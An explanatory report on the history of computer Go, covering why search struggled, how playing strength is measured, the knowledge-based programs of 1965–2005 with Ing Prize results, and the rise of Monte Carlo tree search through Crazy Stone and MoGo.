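# Computer Go from its first programs to AlphaGo: how long it took, and why many expected it to take longer

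## Why was Go harder for computers than chess, and how is playing strength measured?

Computer Go is the branch of artificial intelligence that develops programs to play Go, an ancient Chinese board game. Programmers took it up in the 1960s. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, the best Go programs still lost to ordinary club players. As late as 2014, a leading Go programmer guessed that beating the best professionals was perhaps ten years away. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company Google DeepMind, defeated Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. This was almost two decades after Deep Blue's win and about eight years earlier than the programmer had guessed.

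This report covers how long computers took to reach top-level play. That means beating one of the world's best professionals in a formal match of even games, in which neither side starts with extra stones.

### The rules

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection, or point, of a grid. The official board has 19 lines each way, which makes 361 points. Beginners often learn on a 9-by-9 board. Stones never move once placed. Adjacent stones of one colour form a chain, and a player captures an opponent's chain and removes it from the board by filling the last empty point next to it.

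A group that encloses two separate empty points is therefore safe for good. To capture it, the opponent would have to fill both points, but the rules forbid playing on either one because the stone would have no empty point next to it. Players call such a group alive and a group that cannot escape capture dead.

The players compete for territory. When neither can gain any more, each counts the points their stones occupy or surround, and whoever holds more than half the board wins. Black has the advantage of moving first, so in an even game White gets a few points of compensation, called komi, which was 7.5 points in AlphaGo's games.

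### The method that worked in chess

*Go-bot, Go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) describes how superhuman chess programs work. The program lists every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on, building a tree of possible games. No computer can follow that tree to the end of a chess game, so the program stops after some number of moves and applies an evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a number. In chess, even a crude formula works. It adds up the values of the pieces, with a queen worth much more than a pawn, and adjusts for where they stand. The program then works backwards through the tree, taking the highest number where White is to move and the lowest where Black is, until it reaches the current position and can choose its move.

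Alpha-beta pruning lets a program skip much of the game tree without changing the result of the search. Suppose a chess program is playing White and has found that after move A, Black's best reply still leaves White a pawn ahead, a score of +1. It then examines move B, and the first reply it tries wins White's queen, a score of −9. Black is free to choose that reply, so B is worth −9 at best, and the program can skip the remaining replies because none of them could make B better than A. Pruning skips the most positions when the program tries good moves first. With perfect ordering, the search visits roughly the square root of the number of positions in the full tree, as Allis explains in *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence* (1994).

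### Why it failed in Go

The usual comparison of the two games also comes from Allis's thesis. A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average, a number called the branching factor, and a game lasts about 80 moves, counting each side's moves separately. For Go, the figures are about 250 and 150. Multiplying the branching factor by itself once for each move in the game gives an estimate of the number of possible move sequences.

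| Game | Moves available per turn | Length of a game | Move sequences | Best programs in 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 2.8 | 70 | $10^{31}$ | Narrowly behind the world champion |
| Othello | 10 | 58 | $10^{58}$ | Stronger than the best people |
| Chess | 35 | 80 | $10^{123}$ | Between 100th and 150th in the world |
| Go | 250 | 150 | $10^{360}$ | Weak club player |

Schaeffer and colleagues give somewhat different counts, with roughly 40 possible moves per turn in chess and about 350 moves in a game of Go. These figures widen the gap between the two games.

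The branching factor limits how far ahead a program can search. Deep Thought, the strongest chess program when Allis wrote, searched about ten moves deep on average. With perfect pruning, a chess search of that depth visits on the order of $35^5$ positions, or 53 million. The same depth in Go takes about $250^5$, or nearly a trillion. A Go program that searched 53 million positions would see only between six and seven moves ahead, in a game nearly twice as long as chess.

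Even when a Go program searched six moves deep, it could not tell who was ahead in the resulting position, and this was probably a larger obstacle than the limited search depth. All stones are alike, so counting them is nearly useless. The outcome depends on which stones will live and which empty points will end up as territory, and both can stay unsettled for a hundred moves. A program can easily score a finished game, but to score a half-finished one it must predict how dozens of local fights will turn out.

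*Counting the Score* describes how Müller's program Explorer evaluated a position. It gave +1 for each point safely inside Black's territory, −1 for each point safely inside White's, smaller amounts for points that leaned one way, and zero for the rest. Explorer first had to run separate searches to decide which groups were alive, which made the evaluation slow. The sum was also misleading, because many good moves strengthen a group without enclosing territory, and a move that guards against a hidden threat can even appear to lower the score. Müller found that a program that counted only territory played greedily and spread its stones too thin.

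One of his examples shows why patching the formula was so hard. White holds two corners, each safe on its own. Black plays a stone that threatens both, and White can save only one. A program that evaluates each area separately and adds the results counts both corners as safe until one is lost.

Chess programs have blind spots of this kind too, but deeper search often makes up for them, because the loss soon shows up as a missing piece. Allis wrote in 1994 that in Go, deep search does not make up for a lack of knowledge about patterns of stones. He thought a novice who had played a few hundred games could beat the strongest programs of the day. Little had changed by 2002, when Ken Chen introduced a special issue of the ICGA Journal on computer Go. He wrote that nobody had developed a reasonably good evaluation function for complex positions and that chess-style lookahead was "powerless in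 Go".

Results on the 9×9 board suggest that size alone does not explain why Go took longer than chess. Schaeffer and colleagues count about $10^{38}$ possible positions in 9×9 Go and $10^{45}$ in chess, yet no program beat a top professional in an even 9×9 game until August 2009, twelve years after Deep Blue's victory. The program that did so used a method that needs no evaluation function. The comparison is rough, since far more effort went into chess and an empty 9×9 board still offers 81 first moves.

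Poor evaluation also kept Go programs from improving steadily as computers got faster, the way chess programs did. Chess programs could use the extra processing power to read further ahead. Nick Wedd, who kept a public record of matches between people and programs, notes in computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* that extra processing power did little for Go programs from about 2000 to 2006.

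### Ranks and handicap stones

Go players measure strength by rank. Amateur ranks start at 30 kyu for an absolute beginner and count down to 1 kyu. The next rank is 1 dan, and the dan ranks count upward from there. Müller's *Computer Go* (2017) lists them up to about 6 dan, while the Irish Go Association's *Ranking System* continues to 9 dan.

One grade corresponds to about one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player places before the game starts. A 2-kyu is four grades below a 3-dan, so the 2-kyu takes Black and places four stones on the board. White then makes the first ordinary move, and the two should have about equal chances. The number of stones needed for an even game therefore measures the gap in strength between two players.

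Professionals have a separate scale, from 1 dan to 9 dan, with much smaller differences in strength between ranks. National organisations award these ranks through qualifying tournaments. A professional 1-dan is stronger than nearly all amateurs of any dan grade, so "5 dan" indicates a very different strength for a professional than for an amateur.

### Elo ratings

An Elo rating is a single number for playing strength, and the difference between two ratings gives the expected share of wins. Chance's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* gives the defining rule, which is that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The formula follows:

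$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

If A's rating $R_A$ is 100 points above B's rating $R_B$, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Ten to that power is 0.56, and 1/(1 + 0.56) is 0.64, so A should win about 64% of the games. A 200-point lead gives 76%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the ratings, so adding 1,000 to everyone's rating would not change it. Ratings from separate lists therefore can't be compared unless someone has linked the lists.

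To connect Elo ratings with handicap stones, we need to know how often a player beats someone one grade weaker. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, equates one amateur dan on KGS, an internet Go server, with roughly 230 Elo points, or a 79% chance that the stronger player wins.

### Wedd's conversion

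Programs met human opponents of all ranks, at all sorts of handicaps. To put the results on one graph Wedd adopted a few simple assumptions:

- One amateur grade equals one handicap stone, at every level of play.
- One professional grade equals a third of a stone. A professional 1-dan counts as amateur 6⅓ dan, and a professional 9-dan as amateur 9 dan.
- A handicap of n stones is worth n − ½ stones.

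The odd half comes from Black's advantage of moving first, which is worth about half a move. In an even game, komi cancels this advantage. In a "one-stone handicap", Black puts down one stone, White replies, and there is no komi. This is an ordinary game in which Black keeps the first-move advantage, so the handicap is worth half a stone. Each further stone adds a whole one. Silver and colleagues use the same value for standard handicaps. In their own test games they let White keep the komi, which takes off another half, so a four-stone handicap was worth only three.

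Ranks are easiest to calculate with on a number line, where 1 dan is 1, 1 kyu is 0, 2 kyu is −1 and so on down. A professional of grade p is at 6 + p/3. If a program and a person at level H are evenly matched when the person gives the program a handicap of n stones, the program's level is H − (n − ½). If they are evenly matched without a handicap, the program's level is H.

By 2014, the program Crazy Stone had beaten a top professional after receiving a four-stone handicap. The professional counts as 9 and the handicap as 3½, which puts Crazy Stone at 5½, between amateur 5 and 6 dan. Müller similarly estimated that the best programs just before AlphaGo were 5 to 6 dan, three or four stones from the top.

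A single game is weak evidence of strength, and Wedd treats it as such. At the end of 1997 three Taiwanese trainee professionals, whom he counts as amateur 6-dans, each gave eleven stones to Handtalk, then the leading program. The formula gives 6 − 10½ = −4½, or 5½ kyu, which Wedd rounds to 6 kyu. Two of the trainees lost and one won. He concludes from the trainees' losses only that Handtalk was probably no weaker than 7 kyu, and from the win only that it was probably no stronger than 5 kyu.

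### Where the scale is weak

Wedd lists several faults himself. Human ranks come from national and online systems that do not agree, but he treats nearly all of them alike. The hardware ranges from two-core laptops at an event in November 2014 to the 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips that AlphaGo used in October 2015. The "leading program" at an event may have been a grade or so weaker than the strongest in existence.

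The link between amateur and professional ranks is a convention as well. The European Go Database sets a professional 1-dan equal to an amateur 7-dan and a professional 9-dan to about 9.4, a little higher than Wedd does. The choice of scale doesn't affect Crazy Stone's gap of three and a half stones, because its opponent was a top professional, but it does matter for games against amateurs. A program level with an amateur 6-dan is 3 stones from the top on Wedd's scale and 3.4 on the European one. A professional's rank is also not a reliable guide to current form. On the European Go Federation's 2026 list, a professional 4-dan and a professional 2-dan are two rating points apart, while a single amateur grade is 100 points.

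A more serious problem is that a stone does not mean the same thing at every level. KGS's *Rating System Math* says that the effect of a grade on the chance of winning varies with strength, and that large handicaps probably do not add up linearly. Labelle (2016), in *Elo Win Probability Calculator*, calculates from KGS's figures that a grade is worth 148 Elo points between 30 and 5 kyu and 226 from 2 dan upward. A player one grade stronger would win about 70% of games in the lower range and 79% in the upper. So a program that gains one stone a year is not gaining Elo at a constant rate.

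Games with very large handicaps give the most misleading estimates of a program's strength, because a person who knows the program's weaknesses can keep exploiting them. In 1998 Müller, an amateur 5-dan, gave Many Faces of Go, one of the best programs of its time, a 29-stone handicap and won by 6 points. From this result, Wedd's formula would put the program below 24 kyu, close to a complete beginner, though Müller rates the top programs of that period at perhaps 5 kyu, with "blind spots". Wedd leaves out every game with a handicap of 18 stones or more.

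## How did Go programs work before 2006, and why did they stay weak?

In January 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good introduced Go to readers of New Scientist in *The Mystery of Go* and asked whether a computer could play it. Good (1965) saw two ways to get a program beyond merely legal moves. Programmers could formalise the principles of good strategy or design a program that learns. He expected a reasonable game of Go to be even harder to program than one of chess, because its principles are "more qualitative and mysterious". An experienced player might praise a move for looking influential or combining attack with defence, and criticise another as too timid or too close to the enemy. A computer could use such judgements if someone expressed them as exact quantities, but Good knew of hardly any progress towards that.

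For the next forty years, nearly all the leading Go programs came from people trying to write those judgements down as numbers and rules.

### The earliest programs

Histories of the field disagree about who wrote the first Go program. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* says it was probably Albert Zobrist, who wrote his in 1968 as part of a thesis on pattern recognition. *Computer Go: an AI Oriented Survey* (Bouzy and Cazenave, 2001) names an earlier program, written by D. Lefkovitz in 1960. It also lists a paper by H. Remus, which the histories date to 1962 or 1963, as the first scientific work on the subject. Remus considered how machine learning might apply to Go before Good recommended a learning program. There is no record of games by Lefkovitz's or Remus's program. Remus's was only partly complete in 1962, and the British historians found nothing more about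 Lefkovitz's. Zobrist's is the first program on record to beat a person, an absolute beginner.

Go players see a loose cluster of stones as one group even when the stones do not touch. Zobrist wanted his program to find such clusters too, and he did it with a calculation that he compared to the flow of heat. Zobrist, in *Complex Preprocessing for Pattern Recognition*, printed the numbers for one corner of a board at each stage, and they follow a simple rule:

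1. Give every stone of one colour (say Black) the value +50, every stone of the other colour −50, and every empty point 0.
2. For each point on the board, look at its neighbours up, down, left and right. Add 1 for each neighbour with a positive number and subtract 1 for each neighbour with a negative number. Change all the points at the same moment.
3. Do step 2 four times in total.

Suppose a black stone and a white stone stand on the same line in the middle of an empty board, with three empty points between them. The numbers along that line develop like this:

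| | Black stone | Next to Black | Middle | Next to White | White stone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −50 |
| Round 1 | 50 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −50 |
| Round 2 | 54 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −54 |
| Round 3 | 58 | 5 | 0 | −5 | −58 |
| Round 4 | 62 | 8 | 0 | −8 | −62 |

The point next to Black gains only 1 in each of the first two rounds, because the stone is its only positive neighbour. After that it gains 3 a round, because the points above and below it have turned positive too. The middle point stays at zero and marks the border. If Black had another stone two points above the middle, the middle point would end at +4 and the border would shift towards White.

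This is called an influence function, and most later programs used some version of it. Zobrist's program made twelve 19-by-19 grids of numbers, each for a different feature of the position, and compared them with stored templates. A very simple template might match a positive number next to a negative one, which means two opposing groups meet there.

The calculation is flawed because every stone starts at 50, whether or not the opponent can capture it. A doomed white stone deep inside Black's area still lowers the numbers around it, although a human player would count the whole area as Black's.

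Jon Ryder worked on search instead. In his 1971 Stanford thesis, *Heuristic Analysis of Large Trees as Generated in the Game of Go*, he looked for ways to explore only the relevant parts of the game tree, so that his program could find a move in a moderate amount of time. The program lost to a novice. In London, Jon Diamond wrote what was probably the first Go program to use alpha-beta search, and it played at about 20 to 25 kyu. In 1973 it played a program by Jack Davies of Cambridge in the first match between two computers, which was left unfinished.

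Walter Reitman and Bruce Wilcox began work in 1972 on what Müller calls the first serious program. They interviewed strong players and tried to model how people choose moves. Wilcox devised "sector lines" that divided the board into zones, and the program, Interim.2, reasoned about zones and groups more than about single stones. It looked ahead only to check a particular goal. By 1978 it had beaten a 22-kyu player, and Müller puts the project's level at 15 to 20 kyu. One game cost thousands of dollars in computer time, so nobody could test a change by playing hundreds of games.

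### The knowledge-based programs

Personal computers removed that obstacle in the 1980s, and many hobbyists started writing Go programs. These programs were weak at first. Eight of them played in a London tournament in January 1984, on 13-by-13 boards and small home computers. The British Go Journal's report (March 1984) compared most of them to a 25-kyu human and said the winner was the best at avoiding worthless moves. Wilcox's next program, Nemesis, played at about 20 kyu, according to computer-go.info's *1985 Usenix Computer Go Tournament*.

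By the 1990s the leading programs were Handtalk, Goliath, Go++ and Many Faces of Go. All were commercial products or the work of a single main author. David Fotland wrote Many Faces of Go, which won the United States computer championship in 1988, 1991 and 1992. In *Knowledge Representation in The Many Faces of Go*, Fotland (1993) describes a program that combined alpha-beta search, a rule-based expert system and pattern matching. At the time it was ranked 13 kyu in the USA.

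To judge a position, a program of this kind worked up from single stones to the whole board. First, when a chain had only a few empty points next to it, the program ran a small search of nearby moves to find out whether the opponent could capture it. It also checked which chains were connected. Two chains that share two neighbouring empty points are connected in practice, because if the opponent fills one, the owner can fill the other.

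The program then had to decide which groups were alive. Programmers wrote in the rules players memorize about making two enclosed spaces, or eyes. A group that encloses four points in a straight line is alive, because if the opponent plays on one of the two middle points, the owner takes the other and has two eyes. If the four points form a square, the group is dead, because even if the owner moves first, the opponent's next stone stops the remaining three points from being split into two eyes. For larger spaces, programmers used rough rules based on the length of the outline.

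A group without two eyes may still live by escaping, joining a friendly group or capturing one of the groups surrounding it. If the program ruled out all of these, it treated the dead stones as the opponent's and merged them into the surrounding groups. Then it checked the whole board again, because one group's death can save its neighbour. When it found no more dead groups, it added up the points for each side.

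Programs still used influence functions in this process, but at a later stage than Zobrist's program had. GNU Go, a free program first published in 1989, calculated influence only after deciding which chains were safe from capture, according to the GNU Project's manual. Programmers never agreed on how quickly influence should fade. In Go Intellect it halved with each step away from the stone, while Many Faces of Go divided it by the distance. Three points away, a stone's influence fell to an eighth of its strength in Go Intellect and a third in Many Faces of Go.

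Programs took candidate moves mainly from a library of patterns. Each pattern was a small arrangement of stones and empty points, stored with the move a good player would make there. When part of the board matched a pattern, the program added the stored move to its list of candidates. It then scored each candidate on factors such as the territory it would gain, the friendly groups it would make safe, and the enemy groups it would threaten. Programmers chose the weight of each factor by hand and changed it when the program played badly. Some programs also checked the best few moves with a short search of the full board.

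Each step depended on the one before it, which was a serious weakness. If the program wrongly decided that a large group was dead, it gave all of that group's stones and territory to the other side, and every score it calculated afterwards was wrong too. A rule that was right 95% of the time could still lose the game, because Go games contain many groups and the program had to judge them again on every turn.

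Programs could be excellent at parts of the game and still play the whole game badly. Thomas Wolf's Gotools, which only works out whether a group lives or dies, could solve problems meant for amateur 5-dans and found an error in a printed dictionary of such problems. But it needed a completely enclosed group with at most thirteen empty points, and these rarely arise in real games early enough to be useful. In some endgame positions, a program based on combinatorial game theory, the mathematics of games that split into independent parts, found a sequence one point better than the professionals' own. But it worked only when the remaining fights no longer affected one another, which is usually near the very end.

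Bouzy and Cazenave explain why programmers could not avoid all this by simply counting the board. The simplest formula gives each side its stones and the empty points that touch only its stones. It is correct once both players have filled in everything they can. People stop much earlier, after about 250 moves by Bouzy and Cazenave's estimate, because they can see which stones are dead. A program that used the formula had to play on for about 720 moves before the count came out right, and no search could look that far ahead.

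A few researchers tried to build Go programs that learned, an approach that had succeeded in backgammon. A neural network called TD-Gammon had reached the level of the best human players by playing against itself. It used temporal difference learning, in which the program adjusts its estimate of each position to agree better with its estimate of the positions that follow. Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski applied the method to Go in 1993, in *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go*. They pointed out that stones far apart affect each other over long stretches of the game, which makes Go positions extremely hard to evaluate. By 2001 Bouzy and Cazenave thought this method was the quickest way to get an average Go program, but the best programs still relied on knowledge entered by hand.

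### The Ing Prize

The best record of how strong these programs were comes from a businessman's prize fund. The Ing Foundation of Taiwan sponsored a yearly tournament for Go programs until 2000, and in the later years first place was worth 200,000 Taiwanese dollars (about US$7,000). The winner then played three young Go players. In the later matches these were trainee professionals, usually in their early teens and about as strong as an amateur 6-dan. At most levels the program had to win two of the three games, with a handicap the foundation set in advance. Each prize could be won only once, and the next one required a win with fewer handicap stones.

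The prizes started at 100,000 Taiwanese dollars for a handicap of 17 stones and rose to 400,000 for nine stones and 2 million for four. A program that won four games out of seven without a handicap would have earned 40 million, which was more than US$1 million. Nick Wedd's match list on computer-go.info has these results from 1991 onward:

| Year | Program | Opponents | Handicap | Program's wins | Prize won (Taiwanese dollars) |
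|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Goliath | Three young 5-dans | 17 | 3 of 3 | 100,000 |
| 1991 | Goliath | Three young 5-dans | 15 | 0 of 3 | |
| 1993 | Handtalk | Three 12-year-old 3-dans | 15 | 1 of 3 | |
| 1994 | Go Intellect | Three top youth players | 15 | 0 of 3 | |
| 1995 | Handtalk | Youth champions aged 9 and 10 | 15 | 2 of 3 | 150,000 |
| 1995 | Handtalk | Youth champions aged 9 and 10 | 13 | 2 of 3 | 200,000 |
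| 1996 | Handtalk | Three young players | 11 | 0 of 3 | |
| 1997 | Handtalk | Three trainee professionals | 11 | 2 of 3 | 250,000 |
| 1998 | Many Faces of Go | Three trainee professionals | 9 | 0 of 3 | |
| 1999 | Go4++ | Three trainee professionals | 9 | 0 of 3 | |
| 2000 | Wulu | Three trainee professionals | 9 | 0 of 3 | |

Published accounts of the prizes sometimes differ by one stone because the foundation counted handicaps differently. Its ten-move handicap was eleven stones by the usual Western count.

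Handtalk was the last program to win one of these prizes, in November 1997, and its handicap of eleven stones was still enormous. The next three winners of the tournament each received nine stones and lost all nine of their games in total.

These results probably overstate the programs' strength a little. Each match was only three games, so a program with a 40% chance in each game would win at least two about 35% of the time. It could try again every year until it succeeded, and it never had to defend a prize, so a lucky year counted permanently. Handtalk lost all three games at eleven stones in 1996 before it won two in 1997. The opponents also changed, from 12-year-old 3-dans in 1993 to trainees about three grades stronger by the end of the decade, which makes the handicaps in the table hard to compare.

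### Beating a program by learning its habits

Handtalk's results against the trainees put it at around 6 kyu, nearly equal to Jean-loup Gailly, an amateur 5-kyu. But in 1998 Gailly gave the commercial version of the program a handicap of 17 or 20 stones and still won. The introduction to Wedd's match list gives the handicap as 20, but the table on the same page lists 17 for Handtalk and 20 for Go++, which Gailly also beat that year. At the usual rate of one grade per handicap stone, losing with even 17 stones would make Handtalk weaker than about 21 kyu.

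The version on sale may have been weaker than the one that won the Ing Prize, but Wedd thinks it mattered more that Gailly had spent many games looking for its weaknesses. He estimates that someone who keeps playing the same program can improve their results against it by nine stones or more. A program with fixed rules tends to repeat its mistakes, so a human who sees it misjudge a shape in one game can steer towards that shape in the next. In the same period, Müller beat Many Faces of Go after giving it 29 stones, and the professional Janice Kim beat Handtalk after giving it more than twenty.

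A human 6-kyu who fell into a trap ten times would learn to avoid it, but a program could do so only after its author had noticed the problem, written a new rule and checked that the rule did no damage elsewhere. A program's rank in this period therefore depended heavily on how well its opponent knew it. Real games supported placing programs either eleven stones behind a strong amateur or twenty stones behind a weak one. The more generous figure came from the Ing matches, where the young players had little or no chance to study the program beforehand.

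### Why faster processors hardly helped from 2000 to 2006

Processor speeds were still doubling about every two years, as the British Go Association notes, but the methods in the best Go programs gained little from the extra speed. Part of the reason is that each additional move of lookahead, even with perfect alpha-beta pruning, multiplies the work by about the square root of the number of legal moves. That factor is almost 16 for Go, which has about 250 legal moves, and about 6 for chess. Three doublings in six years make a computer eight times faster, which is enough to search slightly more than one move further in chess but less than one move further in a search of the full Go board.

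This explanation is incomplete, because the leading Go programs hardly used full-board search. They spent most of their computing time on local questions, such as whether a chain could escape. A faster processor answered those questions sooner or somewhat more reliably, but the program then passed the answers to the same hand-written rules and weights. If the rules overvalued a certain kind of position, more search could even make the program play worse, since comparing more positions gave it more chances to find one it overrated. The programs needed better judgement, which improved only as fast as programmers could write it by hand.

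Progress slowed but did not stop. Müller's estimate of perhaps 5 kyu covers the whole period from 1990 to 2005, and according to the British Go Association, programs were still improving in 2006, though more slowly. Gailly beat Go++ in 1998 while giving it 20 stones, but lost to it in 2003 while giving it nine. The evidence is thin, because Wedd's list has only three games between people and programs from 2001 to 2005, after the Ing matches ended. The programs won all three, with handicaps of 15, 9 and 15 stones. Nobody tried those programs at lower handicaps, so we cannot tell from these games how much stronger they could have been.

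Very few people worked on computer Go, and they shared little of what they learned. Bouzy and Cazenave report that the competitions of the 1990s drew up to 40 participants from around the world. Müller lists the top programs with one author each: Chen Zhixing for Handtalk, Mark Boon for Goliath, Michael Reiss for Go++ and David Fotland for Many Faces of Go. Authors could make money selling their programs, and one for a Nintendo console sold 140,000 copies, so they had a reason to keep their methods secret. An author who found a better way to count eyes usually didn't share it. Bouzy and Cazenave had to rely on personal messages for much of what they wrote about the commercial programs.

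GNU Go was the main exception to this secrecy, since anyone could read and change its code. Müller rates it almost equal to the best commercial programs. That suggests the secret methods were not far ahead of the public ones, and that progress was slow more because of the approach than because of any one author. Bouzy and Cazenave had already noticed in 2001 that a very simple program, which judged positions by playing random moves to the end of the game many times, could beat far more complicated ones on a 9-by-9 board.

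## How did Monte Carlo tree search lift programs to strong amateur level?

Monte Carlo methods estimate a quantity by random sampling. The idea of using random games to judge a Go position goes back to the physicist Brügmann (1993), who based the approach in *Monte Carlo Go* on the way physicists simulate a cooling metal. His program Gobble played several hundred random games from the current position to the end, scored each one, and ranked the moves by their average results. Programmers now call such a fast, partly random continuation a playout.

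Gobble used no knowledge of Go except the rules and a ban on filling its own eyes, without which the games would hardly ever end. In one test, Brügmann ran 10,000 playouts from an empty 9×9 board. From these, Gobble estimated that points near the centre were worth about 5 points to Black and the corners only 1 or 2, which matches one of the first things a beginner learns about the small board. Brügmann estimated its strength on that board at about 25 kyu. He admitted that the idea "may sound ridiculous" at first sight.

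According to *Learning to Play* (2026), other Go programmers regarded the experiment as a curiosity, and little came of it for ten years. Then in 2003 Bruno Bouzy and a colleague, Helmstetter, dropped the part of the method borrowed from physics and kept the random games. Their programs played many random games after each candidate move and compared the average results. Gelly and Silver (2011), in *Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go*, call these the first competitive Go programs of the kind. Computers had become perhaps thirty times faster since 1993, which matters a great deal because the method needs thousands of games for every move.

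### Why bad games give a useful estimate

Programs had always been able to score a finished game by counting stones and surrounded points. A playout continues to the end of the game, so this count, which is useless in the middle of a game, scores it exactly.

The moves in a playout are terrible, but both sides play equally badly, so many of the blunders cancel out. The average mostly measures how hard each side's position is to spoil. A group with two eyes survives however long the random play goes on. A cramped group dies in some playouts and lives in others, so the average splits its points between Black and White. Müller's Explorer needed hand-written rules to give partial value to points that only leaned toward one side, but averaging over playouts does this automatically.

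Randomness also helps. Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues (2012), in *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, consider a player with fixed rules who finds the right move in 90% of positions. This player always continues from a given position in the same way, so one mistake in that continuation makes the estimate wrong every time. Random choices spread the mistakes over many different games.

Random error also shrinks at a known rate, halving each time the number of playouts quadruples. In an even position, the standard error of the estimated win rate is about 5 percentage points after 100 playouts and half a point after 10,000.

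Another kind of error does not shrink with more playouts. Suppose Black makes a threat that White can stop at only one of ten points. If White picks among the ten at random, the threat seems to work about 90% of the time, even over a million playouts, but a competent White would always stop it. Brügmann saw this in Gobble's games, where "nonsense threats" were the main reason it lost points in the endgame.

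### Crazy Stone joins playouts to a tree

Removing that error requires a search tree, so that the opponent in the playouts starts finding the right reply. Bouzy had already tried one, growing it level by level and deleting the moves that looked bad after each round. In *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2006), Rémi Coulom objected that such a program may delete a good move before seeing the strong follow-up that makes it good. His program, Crazy Stone, deleted no moves. It gave each move a share of the playouts according to the estimated chance that it was better than the current best move, and never let that share fall to zero.

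Coulom also had to decide how to value a position after the program had tried several moves from it. The average of all its playouts is too low, because it includes games that began with bad moves. The best move's value is too high when there are few playouts, because the move that looks best is probably the luckiest. He tested both estimates on 1,500 positions, comparing each with the result of a search twice as long. After 128 playouts, the average was typically off by about 6 points and the best move's value by about 42. After 262,144 playouts, the best move's value was slightly more accurate than the average. Crazy Stone therefore used a mixture that started near the average and moved towards the best move's value as playouts accumulated.

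Crazy Stone won a KGS tournament for programs on the 9×9 board. Coulom thought luck had played a part because the tournament had only six rounds, so he ran matches of 100 games. Crazy Stone beat Bouzy's Indigo in 61% of games. Against GNU Go it won 25% of games with four minutes per game, 32% with eight and 36% with sixteen. GNU Go was still stronger and needed only about 22 seconds a game, but Crazy Stone improved with more time, which had hardly been true of Go programs for years.

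### The four steps

Coulom's combination became known as Monte Carlo tree search, or MCTS. Winands, in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, defines it as a search that needs no evaluation function and repeats four steps for as long as there is time:

1. Selection: start from the current position and go down the stored tree, taking the move with the highest score at each position, until the game reaches a position the tree does not contain.
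2. Expansion: add that position to the tree.
3. Playout: finish the game from there with fast, partly random moves.
4. Back-up: return along the same path, add one visit to every move on it, and add one win to each move made by the side that won.

In the example of the threat, Black's move looks excellent for the first few playouts. Then the program begins to store White's replies in the tree. The reply that stops the threat wins more often for White than the others, so the selection step chooses it more and more, and Black's win rate falls from 90% towards its true value. The program ends up searching a few lines deeply and most lines hardly at all, using only the playout results to choose between them.

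### Choosing which move to try next

Everything depends on the score in the selection step. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, working in Budapest, published the rule that most programs adopted in the same year as Coulom's paper. Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, treat each position as a row of slot machines with unknown odds. A gambler wants to play the machine with the best record, but a machine with a poor record may only have had bad luck. Their rule, called UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), gives each move the score

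$$\frac{\text{wins}}{\text{visits}} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{\text{visits}}}$$

where N is the number of visits to the position and c is a constant that the programmer sets. The fraction is the move's win rate so far. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty, large for a move the program has rarely tried.

Take a position with N = 100 visits and three moves:

| Move | Wins / visits | Win rate | Square root | Score, c = 1 | Score, c = 0.3 |
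|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33 / 60 | 0.55 | 0.277 | 0.827 | 0.633 |
| B | 15 / 30 | 0.50 | 0.392 | 0.892 | 0.618 |
| C | 4 / 10 | 0.40 | 0.679 | 1.079 | 0.604 |

With c = 1 the program explores by trying C next. C has the worst record, but ten visits are too few to rule it out. If C then loses four times in a row, its score drops below B's and the program switches to B. With c = 0.3 the bonus counts for less, so the program exploits A, which has the best record. A's bonus shrinks with each visit while B's slowly grows, so even if A keeps winning 55% of the time, the program tries B after 28 more playouts.

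A program can miss the best move after a few unlucky playouts if it explores too little, but exploring too much wastes time on bad moves. Wang and Gelly, in *Modifications of UCT and sequence-like simulations for Monte-Carlo Go*, measured both effects in their program MoGo on the 9×9 board. Their formula also accounted for how much each move's results varied, so its multiplier is not quite the c above. MoGo won 3% of its games against GNU Go with the multiplier at 0.05, about 40% with it near 1, and 20% with it at 6.

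Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that under their rule the chance of choosing a wrong move approaches zero as the number of playouts grows. They tested the rule on artificial game trees and on the problem of steering a sailing boat in changing wind, but not on Go. The proof does not guarantee that a Go program will get close to the best move in the time allowed, and Gelly and Schoenauer's group warn that convergence can take very long.

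### What MoGo added

MoGo, written in France by Yizao Wang and Sylvain Gelly, was the first Go program to use UCT. From August 2006 it ranked first among 142 programs on a server where 9×9 programs played one another. MoGo counted a win as 1 and a loss as 0, whatever the margin, while the first Crazy Stone had averaged the scores in points. Gelly and Silver explain that counting only wins and losses works better because it makes a program take risks when behind and play safe when ahead, as strong players do.

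MoGo's main improvement was to make the playouts less random by choosing each move from a short list of rules. If the opponent's last move had left some stones one move from capture, the program tried to save them. Otherwise it looked at the eight points around the last move for a move that matched one of a few 3×3 patterns, such as one that cuts two enemy chains apart. If it found none, it captured stones if it could, and otherwise played at random. With 70,000 playouts per move, these rules raised MoGo's win rate against GNU Go from 41% to 80%.

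Older programs had stored thousands of patterns to find good moves, but MoGo used its handful for a different purpose. When Wang and Gelly applied these patterns all over the board instead of only beside the last move, the estimates became less accurate. They concluded that a playout needs sensible sequences of attack and reply more than it needs good single moves. Later work at least partly supported them. Gelly and Schoenauer's group reported that a stronger playout player can make the whole program weaker, because it becomes too predictable and repeats the same mistakes in every playout. In another program, Erica, the playouts were adjusted until their average result agreed with a deep search, without trying to make the individual moves strong. Erica won the 19×19 event at the 2010 Computer Olympiad.

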